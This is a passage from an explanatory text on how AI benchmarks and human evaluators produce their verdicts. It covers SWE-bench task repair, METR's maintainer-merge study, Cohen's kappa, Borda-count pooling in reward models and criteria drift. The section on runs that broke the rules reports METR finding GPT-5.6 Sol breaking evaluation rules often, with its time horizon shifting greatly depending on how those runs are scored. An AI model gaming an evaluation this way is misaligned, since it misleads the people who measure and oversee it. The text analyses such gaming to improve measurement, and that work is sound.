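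In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) edited the task instructions. Their revision for Scale AI repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, about half because of faults in the grading software rather than the task. In 141 tasks, the hidden tests depended on something the instruction never stated. The engineers' rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour that the developer's fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the fix achieves it. They did not edit tests to match instructions, and they generally discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. After each edit, a second engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone, and the engineers kept the edit only if that solution passed.

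One repaired task comes from vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications on a computer. The instruction was to use the name of an application's folder if the scanner could not read the application's name. Models reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the developer's code removed `.app`. No model had passed this task, but after the instruction was changed to include removing `.app`, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on it passed.

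Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Strengthening the instruction changes it too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes resolving an original issue from resolving a curated specification. With the new vuls instruction, a model only had to follow directions, whereas before it had to guess what the user would want to see in a list of applications. The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised set. This is strong evidence that it can build what a careful description asks for, at least on public code it may have seen in training. It does not show how well the system handles the requests people normally write, which leave things out.

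Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to write new tests for patches that had passed all their SWE-bench Verified tests. A new test counted against a patch if the patch failed it and the developer's fix passed it. The new tests rejected 26.8% of the patches. Some of these are surely wrong, but the method treats the developer's fix as the standard. Where the issue leaves a behaviour open, a patch can differ from that fix without being wrong, so the 26.8% probably includes some valid patches.

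### The maintainers' standard

After a patch to an open-source project passes the tests, a maintainer, someone who looks after the project, still reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for changes. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing this review with the hidden tests.

Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, and asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should overlook missing tests. A patch counted as a success only if it passed the hidden tests and a maintainer would merge it. Averaged over five models, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the rate of passing the hidden tests.

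This gap already includes a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the three projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no such correction, because every human patch passes its own tests.

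Without the correction, the average gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the hidden tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The division rests on an assumption about why the maintainers turned down human patches. Let s be the share of tasks on which a model wrote a patch that deserves merging. If reviewers accept 68% of those patches and none of the others, the observed merge rate is 0.68s, and a rate of 34% gives s = 50%. But inconsistent reviewers presumably also accept some patches that they should reject. If they accept one in ten of these, the observed rate is

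0.68s + 0.1(1 − s),

and 34% gives s = 41%. The true gap between the tests and the maintainers would then be wider than METR's corrected figure.

The 68% is also uncertain, since it comes from only 47 patches, about 32 of which were accepted. That result is compatible with a long-run rate from roughly 54% to 80%, which would turn the same 34% into anything from 63% down to 43%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

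The maintainers may have had good reasons for rejecting human patches, since a project's standards can change after it merges a patch. Most of the rejected patches seem to have been close to acceptable, because the maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted patches that reached that 80% mark as successes, the models' scores were again about half of their scores on the hidden tests.

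Maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not resolve the issue or broke other parts of the code, and the tests had missed these mistakes. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These requirements are not written in the issue. They come from the project's norms, much as a worker's duty to walk around the vase came from law and custom rather than the contract. A test score and a merge rate can both be accurate, because they measure success against different effective specifications.

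The comparison shows that a score of 60% on the hidden tests does not mean maintainers would merge 60% of the patches. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after getting feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed Sphinx and one reviewed pytest, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers. METR also found that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but it regards this as weak evidence. The difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a large margin of error, when METR kept only the models that were the best available when released.

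### Why METR found so few valid solutions rejected

METR's calculation assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks. They would have merged a patch for only one of the tasks (3.7%). This result seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that more than half of the tasks it audited were flawed.

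The two samples are very different. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, and covered three projects, which do not include pylint, Django or SymPy.

The share of failed patches that are valid also depends on the model, and it grows as models improve. Suppose that 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject every valid patch except the original developer's, and that a model writes valid patches equally often on these tasks and the others. A model that does so half the time will fail 210 of the 420 fair tasks and all 80 unfair ones, so 40 of its 290 failed patches (14%) are valid. A model that does so 95% of the time will fail 21 fair tasks and the same 80 unfair ones, so 76 of its 101 failed patches (75%) are valid. METR's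 patches came from several models, some of them from 2024, while the tasks in OpenAI's audit were those left after o3 had solved the rest.

Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch that a test had rejected. An unfair test can still correctly reject a particular patch. A maintainer might also reject a patch that fixes the issue because the code is clumsy. METR would then count the hidden tests' rejection as correct, even if they failed the patch for a different and worse reason.

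METR's 3.7% rate comes from one case in 27, and such a result would still not be very surprising if the true rate were as high as 18%. Based on that rate, METR can reasonably think that its own comparison is not badly off, and it found that correcting for the rate changed little. But the rate is poor evidence about the hardest tasks in the benchmark, which largely decide the order of the best models.

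### Runs that broke the rules

Some results depend on which of a model's attempts the tester counts. A clear recent example is the time horizon, a measure that METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much sooner than people do.

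METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do each task and times them, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model several times on each task, marks every run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve. For a task that takes people t hours, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

with the same function σ that links reward scores to verdicts. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of two hours would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

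In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected the model breaking the evaluation's rules more often than it had for any other public model tested with the same software. METR normally marks runs that break the rules as failures, but it also calculated the result under other scoring rules.

| How METR counted runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
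|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Only the evaluator's rule changes, and the result varies by a factor of more than 20.

Suppose a model makes thirty attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds within the rules in ten, fails in ten, and breaks the rules in ten. If β is 1, the fitted horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Counting the ten rule-breaking runs as failures makes the ratio 10 to 20 and the horizon 8 hours. Leaving them out makes the ratio 10 to 10 and the horizon 16 hours. Counting them as successes makes the ratio 20 to 10 and the horizon 32 hours. The choice matters more when the curve is flatter. If β is 0.5, the ratio is squared, and the three horizons become 4, 16 and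 64 hours.

METR's real data are more fragile, because long tasks are scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. A few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and leaving out the doubtful runs removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures are above that. It doesn't consider the third, 11.3 hours, a robust measurement of what the model can do either.

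Marking the doubtful runs as failures measures how often the model gets an acceptable result under the conditions of the test. As an estimate of ability, this figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because it assumes the model could not have done the task properly in those runs, and nobody knows whether it could. Counting the runs as successes measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. This figure is weak evidence of how long a software task the model can do, since in those runs the mark did not depend on doing the task as set.

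Leaving out the rule-breaking runs assumes that the model breaks rules as often on tasks it could have done as on tasks it couldn't. If it mostly breaks rules when it is stuck, leaving those runs out removes mostly failures, and the horizon comes out too long. If rule-breaking is unrelated to difficulty, leaving them out is fair but wastes data. METR's three figures don't show which is the case.

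Someone must first decide which runs broke the rules. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score each one. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and general instructions can affect how often a model produces such runs. If the instructions do not clearly exclude an approach, the reviewers complete the specification by deciding whether that approach was allowed, after the model has already acted.

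METR still believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that their review did not change its conclusions.

The pass standard also affects time horizons. In its study of maintainers, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when passing meant passing the hidden tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the code. METR is more confident that the 50-minute estimate is too high than about the exact size of the difference, because few tasks in SWE-bench Verified differ greatly in length.

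Other choices usually have smaller effects. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours, under various assumptions. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper, even though this change can only improve the model's record. Leaving out tasks whose descriptions are public lowered it to just over 7 hours. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that most individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and most expert estimates within a factor of four. A published horizon reflects all of these decisions, which is one reason the margins around it are so wide. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

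## Evaluators who disagree and criteria that change

METR could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which scoring rule produced each figure. Developers rarely know which standard produced each verdict they train on. Many people give those verdicts, often over months. They may fill the gaps in a task description differently from one another or change their minds along the way, so a target built from all the verdicts may not match any one person's standard.

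### Slips and different completions

Two evaluators may give opposite verdicts on the same output because one of them slipped, or because they completed the instruction differently.

Collecting more verdicts reduces the effect of evaluators' slips, but it doesn't resolve disagreements that arise because evaluators complete the specification differently. If an output has a clear fault and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing it, more verdicts make the majority more likely to catch it. If another output falls in a gap in the specification and 60% of the available evaluators would pass it, more verdicts won't remove the disagreement.

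| Evaluators on the panel | Chance that the majority fails the faulty output | Chance that the majority passes the output in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A large panel almost always catches the fault. Its majority on the output in the gap is nearly as predictable, but that majority only shows which way of filling the gap is more common among the people the developer hired. The 40% who disagree have not made an error that averaging could cancel, and a panel of different people might have the opposite majority. A stable majority label therefore doesn't show that the task description settles the question.

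We can't tell from one verdict per person whether the evaluators are torn or firmly divided, as with the 80–20 split over the two summaries. If 60% of them pass an output, two evaluators chosen at random disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time in either case. If the same people were asked again without seeing their earlier verdicts, torn evaluators would contradict themselves 48% of the time, while evaluators who fill the gaps in the specification the same way each time never would. Clifford and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models, comparing how often a model agreed with itself and with other models.

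### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of outputs on which two evaluators give the same verdict. This share can look high when nearly everything passes. Suppose two evaluators each pass 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 86:

| | Second evaluator passes | Second evaluator fails |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator passes | 83 | 7 |
| First evaluator fails | 7 | 3 |

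Cohen's kappa allows for chance, as Fleiss' kappa did for the three automated graders, but it compares two evaluators:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86, and p_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. If each evaluator had passed 50 outputs, the same 86 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.72.

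The figure is low because the evaluators rarely agreed on which outputs should fail. Of the 17 outputs that at least one evaluator failed, both failed only 3. A developer using these verdicts to find bad outputs would get a very different list from each evaluator.

Kappa can mislead as well, because it depends on how many bad outputs the sample contains. Take two evaluators who each catch 80% of bad outputs and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, with independent errors. If half of the outputs are bad, they agree on 79% of outputs and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are bad, they agree on 89% but kappa falls to 0.33, even though their error rates are the same. It therefore makes sense to report agreement, kappa and the pass rate together.

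### Ten physicians grading the same answers

Expert evaluators disagree too, even on questions with a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians each grade the same 1,000 answers, which came from five language models answering 200 questions. The questions, each with one blank to fill, came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. They worked independently and did not discuss their standards.

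On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers that both had judged, and the mean kappa was 0.61. Raw agreement overstated the physicians' consistency most for two models, whose answers the consensus accepted only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. Two people who each accepted 13.6% of answers at random would agree 76.5% of the time.

The physicians' guidelines included examples of how to judge differences in detail. Phylloquinone, the chemical name for vitamin K, counted as correct for "vitamin K", but blood group "O" did not for "O negative". The guidelines also required physicians to accept differences in detail that preserved the core medical meaning and to reject answers that were too vague. A physician who met an answer unlike any of the examples had to decide which instruction applied. Some of the disagreement probably comes from such decisions and some from slips or differences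 in knowledge. The physicians graded each answer only once, so the figures cannot show how much each cause contributed.

The ten physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, based on their own impression, and they agreed much less on difficulty than on correctness. Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance as kappa does but can cover all ten physicians at once. Alpha was 0.21 for difficulty and averaged 0.60 for correctness. The guidelines defined a correct answer but not a hard question, which may explain part of the difference.

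Each physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine more often than with any one colleague on average (88.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71). Averaging out individual mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would physicians completing the specification in different ways. If 60% of evaluators always pass an output and 40% always fail it, two evaluators chosen at random agree 52% of the time, while an evaluator agrees with the majority 60% of the time, even though none of them has made a mistake.

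The benchmark contains another 3,600 questions, for which Philipp and colleagues could not afford ten verdicts each. Two physicians graded each of the 18,000 answers to these questions, and the tenth physician added a vote on the 2,770 where the two produced no majority. That vote settled 2,537 of them, so one person determined about 14% of the labels, including many of the hardest to call. If this physician was unusually strict about vague answers, those labels reflect that strictness.

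### What pooling does to a minority's strong preference

When several evaluators compare the same pair of outputs, developers usually keep the majority's choice. If 60% prefer output A to output B, the label is A, however much the others dislike A.

Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, so they only slightly prefer A. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The mean value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and the mean value of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. B has a much higher mean value, but the majority label is A. Keeping every verdict instead of only the majority label does not help, because a reward model learns how often evaluators prefer A, not how strongly.

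Averaging evaluators' scores assumes that one person's 0.9 represents the same amount of value as another's, but nothing in the evaluators' choices supports that assumption. Evaluators who know that a developer will average their scores can also exaggerate them. Still, a developer who uses a majority vote is also deciding how much a strong preference should count, because the vote gives it the same weight as a weak one.

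In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how a reward model pools verdicts. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an evaluator's verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is, the day of the week, or whether the evaluator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In their illustration, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

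Let p(a, b) be the share of verdicts, across all hidden contexts, that favour output a over output b, and set p(a, a) to one half. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over every output b in the set, including a itself. The name comes from a voting rule in which each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda counts.

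A short argument shows why. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each output, added up over all its opponents, equals the observed one:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

If output a has a higher score than output c, every term on the left is larger for a than for c. The sum on the right must then be larger for a too, and that sum is the Borda count multiplied by the number of outputs. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. It does not change the order.)

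The order of two outputs can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank A first, B second and C last. The table shows the Borda counts for two possible rankings by the other 40%.

| Ranking by the other 40% | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then C | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.17 | A |
| B, then C, then A | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 | B |

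In both rows, the same 60% of evaluators prefer A to B. The rows differ only in whether the minority evaluators rank C above A. When they do, A's average falls and the reward model scores B above A, even though most evaluators prefer A.

Evaluators in the minority therefore have a reason to lie. If their true ranking of the outputs is B, A, C, they can get the result they want by claiming to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, drawing on known results about voting. An annotator who doesn't know how the training works is unlikely to lie in this way, but an organised group could.

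The theorem assumes unlimited verdicts, an equal chance of comparing any two outputs, and a model free to give each output any score. Real reward models see few pairs for each prompt and fill in the rest from similar prompts, so the Borda count only approximates their rankings. The proof still shows that pooling verdicts without recording the context is a choice of voting rule, even if the developer didn't realise it. If evaluators instead gave numerical scores and engineers fitted a model to them by least squares, the model would learn the mean value of each output, which would favour B in the example above.

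### Three ways to handle disagreement

A developer who expects evaluators to fill the gaps in a task description differently can prescribe one reading, record the disagreement, or specify the context before asking for a preference. Each option changes the question that evaluators answer. The table applies all three to the two summaries of the incident report, using invented results.

| Remedy | Question put to 100 evaluators | Choices | What the developer still has to decide |
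|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe one reading | Which summary follows our rule that open risks must appear? | 97 choose B | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Record the disagreement | Which summary do you prefer? | 80 choose B, 20 choose A | What a model should do about the 20 |
| Fix the context | The manager must decide today whether to notify customers. Which summary serves her better? | 92 choose B | Which context applies to a new request |

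Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished the first two remedies in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022). In prescriptive annotation, guidelines tell annotators to apply one belief that the dataset's creators chose. In descriptive annotation, annotators apply their own beliefs. The creators can use prescriptive data to train a model that applies one standard consistently, and descriptive data to study how people's beliefs differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that creators should openly choose one of the two, because a dataset that leaves annotators partly free serves neither purpose well.

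When annotators follow a prescribed standard, disagreement is a sign of mistakes or unclear guidelines and the developer should try to reduce it, but when they report their own beliefs, it is part of the result. By this reading, the physicians' disagreement about correct answers is a problem for the benchmark, while their disagreement about difficulty is a finding about physicians. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, which is close to the descriptive approach. But the reward model combined their verdicts into one score, so the project turned a range of beliefs into a single training standard.

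Prescribing a reading gives the developer consistent labels at fairly low cost, but it does not make the reading correct. High agreement may show only that annotators have learned the guidelines. Prescribing a reading suits the questions that Coyne would leave to the developer. On contested questions, it hides disagreement that remains among users.

#### Recording the disagreement

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train on disagreement, in which a reward model predicts the share of people who would prefer one output to another instead of one annotator's choice. According to the paper, annotators often disagree because a prompt, such as "What's the best season of the year?", has several correct answers, or because two answers say the same thing in different words.

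Researchers tested an existing reward model on 150 pairs of outputs from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each output, and the researchers averaged their estimates. The correlation between the model's predictions and these averages was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several correct answers.

They then retrained the model with estimates of disagreement. Collecting new human verdicts on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they asked the language model Llama 3 for ten verdicts on each pair. If j of n verdicts favour one output, the margin is

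m = |j − n/2| / (n/2),

which is 1 when the verdicts are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The new training rule pushes the reward model to separate two outputs by a wider gap when the margin is larger. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed for the others (0.80 in both cases).

This is a modest gain on 106 pairs, and the estimates on both sides are indirect. Three people's guesses about what ten people would choose may differ from what ten people actually choose. Ten verdicts from one language model measure how often that model contradicts itself, which may not match how often people disagree with one another. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for diverse annotators, and that synthetic verdicts may misrepresent some groups of users.

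Siththaranjan and colleagues also record disagreement, but without extra verdicts. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range suggests that some hidden context affects the verdicts. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two objectives without labels showing which comparisons were which. They then made the reward model cautious by scoring each output at the low end of its range. This greatly reduced how often the model preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

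Neither method determines what a policy should do when evaluators disagree. Caution is sensible when avoiding harm is one of the objectives. In the example where the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, caution would also protect the minority, who value A at 0. But when 20% of evaluators dislike an output as a matter of taste, caution gives them a veto over the other 80%.

#### Fixing the context

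Pitis and colleagues argue that a range of scores shows that the better output depends on something but doesn't identify what. They propose stating the context first and then asking for a preference. They note that human annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons when the context is missing.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs, for a study of preferences that depend on context. The examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two outputs, but different contexts that reverse which output is preferred. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One student is writing for a nutrition class and needs facts about vitamins and the dish's history. The other is entering a business competition and needs an argument about sales. The essay that begins with nutrition suits the first student, and the one that begins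 with profits suits the second.

People who judged 100 of these examples agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time when the context was a short criterion and 95% of the time when it was a scenario. Pitis and colleagues designed the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known, whereas the 65% agreement rate comes from ordinary comparisons that include close calls. The results therefore don't show that adding context generally raises agreement from 65% to 95%. They do show that supplying missing information can remove much of the apparent disagreement when people disagree because that information is missing.

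Supplying the wrong context can be worse than supplying none. Pitis and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error. Let c be the true context and ĉ the one that the developer supplies. The error in the predicted advantage of A over B is then at most the sum of

- the error the reward model would make if it were given c, and
- the difference between its predictions for c and for ĉ.

In the earlier incident-summary example, A's advantage was 1 for a manager who wants an overview and −2 for a manager with a decision to make. A reward model that predicted both values exactly would make no error of the first kind. But if a developer specified that every manager wants an overview, the model would predict 1 instead of −2 for a manager with a decision to make, an error of 3.

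Their test on 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, shows how hard it can be to find the right context. Their reward model predicted 77.2% of the users' choices without any context, and 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies. The figure rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which reply the user had chosen, but this is too high, because a context written by someone who knows the answer can reveal the answer. The small gain from guessing suggests that the prompt often doesn't contain the information that decides the preference. A user's earlier choices may reveal more. In a test with five invented user profiles, 32 earlier choices gave most of the benefit of knowing the profile.

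Automated graders may also ignore the context they receive. Pitis and colleagues told several models to look for bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings. In 69.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the smaller instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 still favoured the response that users had preferred. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39.3%, whereas a grader that fully followed the instruction should have done so in close to none. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but a developer can run the same check on any grader.

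Evaluators have less to disagree about when the context is more specific. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is B", and every evaluator would choose B, but whoever wrote the context would have all the discretion. Fixing the context is therefore most useful when it describes checkable facts about the user. It cannot settle disagreements about value.

### Criteria drift

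A developer who relies on one evaluator may still end up with several standards, because people change their criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that proposes grading criteria, writes automated checks for them, and selects the checks that best match a person's grades.

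Nine practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, took part in the study. All had experience building products on language models. Each received 100 tweets and GPT-3.5's attempts to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each one. They had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks, grading outputs with a thumbs up or down and thinking aloud as they worked. Two chose to grade some outputs before selecting criteria, and the others selected criteria first.

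The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Starting with grading helped, but those who did so still revised their criteria later. Several changed earlier grades.

Two of the changes illustrate different kinds of drift. One practitioner noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag should count if the model removed the symbol. The original criterion did not cover this case, so the practitioner was filling a gap that the outputs had revealed. Two other practitioners at first failed any output whose list contained anything but proper nouns. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to require only that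 most entries be proper nouns. They were loosening an existing criterion to suit what the model usually produced.

Drift can also go unnoticed because evaluators conceal it. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The recorded grades then look consistent even though the evaluator's standard has changed.

The study covered nine people, mostly working on one task in a single short session, and Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many grades would have changed or how much a model's score would have moved. They doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare evaluators to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes, and to courts, whose standards never become entirely fixed. Their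 conjecture is reasonable, but a 40-minute session can't test it.

### Better understanding or the influence of the outputs

Evaluators may change their criteria because they understand the task better, or because they have come to expect whatever the model happens to produce. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this drift is genuine and how much comes from people overfitting to the outputs they see.

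Their study separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write after. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used such services. Each read three prompts from their field, such as a request for diet advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and revised their criteria or added more. Five language models went through the same two stages.

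Some of the later criteria seem to reflect better understanding. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against recommending either. The rule would apply to any answer to that prompt, and it presumably came from professional knowledge the dietitian already had but had not thought to write down.

Evaluators based other criteria on the form of the answers. Before the dietitians saw any answers, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Experts began to ask for bulleted lists and encouraging language after reading answers that had them. The three groups' criteria became more alike at this stage because they described features of the same texts.

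The language models went furthest in turning what the outputs did into requirements. In one algebra task, a student needed a hint, and a teacher added the criterion that an answer should stop after the first step. A language model that had read the same answers added the criterion that they should set out the next steps in solving the equation. An evaluator who adds criteria this way can end up rewarding an output's faults.

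Szymanski and colleagues explain the changes partly as belief updating, in which people revise their standards in response to new evidence and tend to move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. But their design cannot show how much of the change was belief updating, because everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each prompt. People's criteria would have converged whether the answers taught them something about the task or merely influenced them.

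An experiment could test whether evaluators' criteria change because they understand the task better or because the outputs they see shape what they ask for. One group could read answers with bulleted lists while another read answers in plain paragraphs. A better understanding of the task should lead both groups to similar criteria. If each group asked for the format it had seen, the outputs would be shaping the criteria. Researchers could also ask both groups to grade a third set of outputs that neither had seen, and check whether the groups agreed more than they had at the start.

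In the meantime, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before reading any outputs, and then review the outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Writing criteria first protects the standards experts already hold, and comparing those criteria with the ones they have after the review shows what the outputs changed. But this step cannot supply criteria that nobody thinks of in advance. While grading, one of Shankar and colleagues' practitioners found rules that were missing from the prompt and would not have listed them at the start.

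Automated graders can also influence evaluators. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners refined criteria for a language model that graded outputs and explained its verdicts. Besides rewriting the criteria or switching to another grader, some practitioners changed their own verdicts. Sometimes the grader's verdict may have revealed something they had missed. But changing a human verdict to match the grader's raises measured agreement just as much as correcting the grader does. High agreement at the end is therefore weak evidence that the grader learned the person's original standard.

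### Detecting drift by regrading

When an evaluator's criteria change, the early and late verdicts have different effective specifications. A reward model trained on all of them cannot separate the two, because its training data includes the outputs but not the dates. Siththaranjan and colleagues list the date among their examples of hidden context, so one evaluator who changes standards affects training in the same way as two evaluators who disagree.

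Suppose an evaluator favours longer summaries in the first 700 comparisons, then decides brevity matters more and favours shorter ones in the remaining 300. The reward model learns that the evaluator prefers the longer summary 70% of the time. Optimisation may then produce a policy that almost always writes long summaries, which the evaluator no longer wants. The outcome depends on how many comparisons came before the evaluator's change of mind.

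Test scores have the same problem. Testers can detect it by asking the evaluator to grade a fixed sample of outputs again later. The outputs must be identical, the evaluator should not see the earlier grades, and the tester should mix the old outputs with new ones so that the evaluator has less reason to try to be consistent.

Suppose an evaluator passes 60 of 100 outputs in March and 72 of the same 100 in May. Fifteen grades have changed from fail to pass, and three from pass to fail. If slips alone caused these changes, each would be about equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The evaluator has almost certainly become more lenient. If the same evaluator had graded an old model in March and its successor in May, a rise from 60% to 72% would be no evidence that the successor was better.

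An evaluator can also change criteria without changing the pass rate, by passing some outputs that used to fail and failing as many that used to pass. To detect this, the tester needs to know how often the evaluator changes verdicts through slips alone. Regrading part of the sample after a few days gives an estimate. If 6% of verdicts change within a few days and 20% over two months, most of the later changes probably reflect new criteria. If both figures are 20%, the evaluator is inconsistent but has not necessarily drifted.

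The same person also has to give the second verdict. In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of the patches that projects had already merged. Other maintainers may have approved those patches originally, so the rate may partly reflect differences between people.

Regrading cannot show which standard is better. If the evaluator stands by the later one, as a teacher might after revising a marking scheme, the early outputs need regrading before anyone combines them with the late ones. If the evaluator became more lenient only because they got used to a model's habits, the late outputs need regrading instead. To tell which has happened, the tester can show the evaluator some outputs whose verdicts changed, along with both verdicts, and ask why.

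## Mistakes that evaluators share

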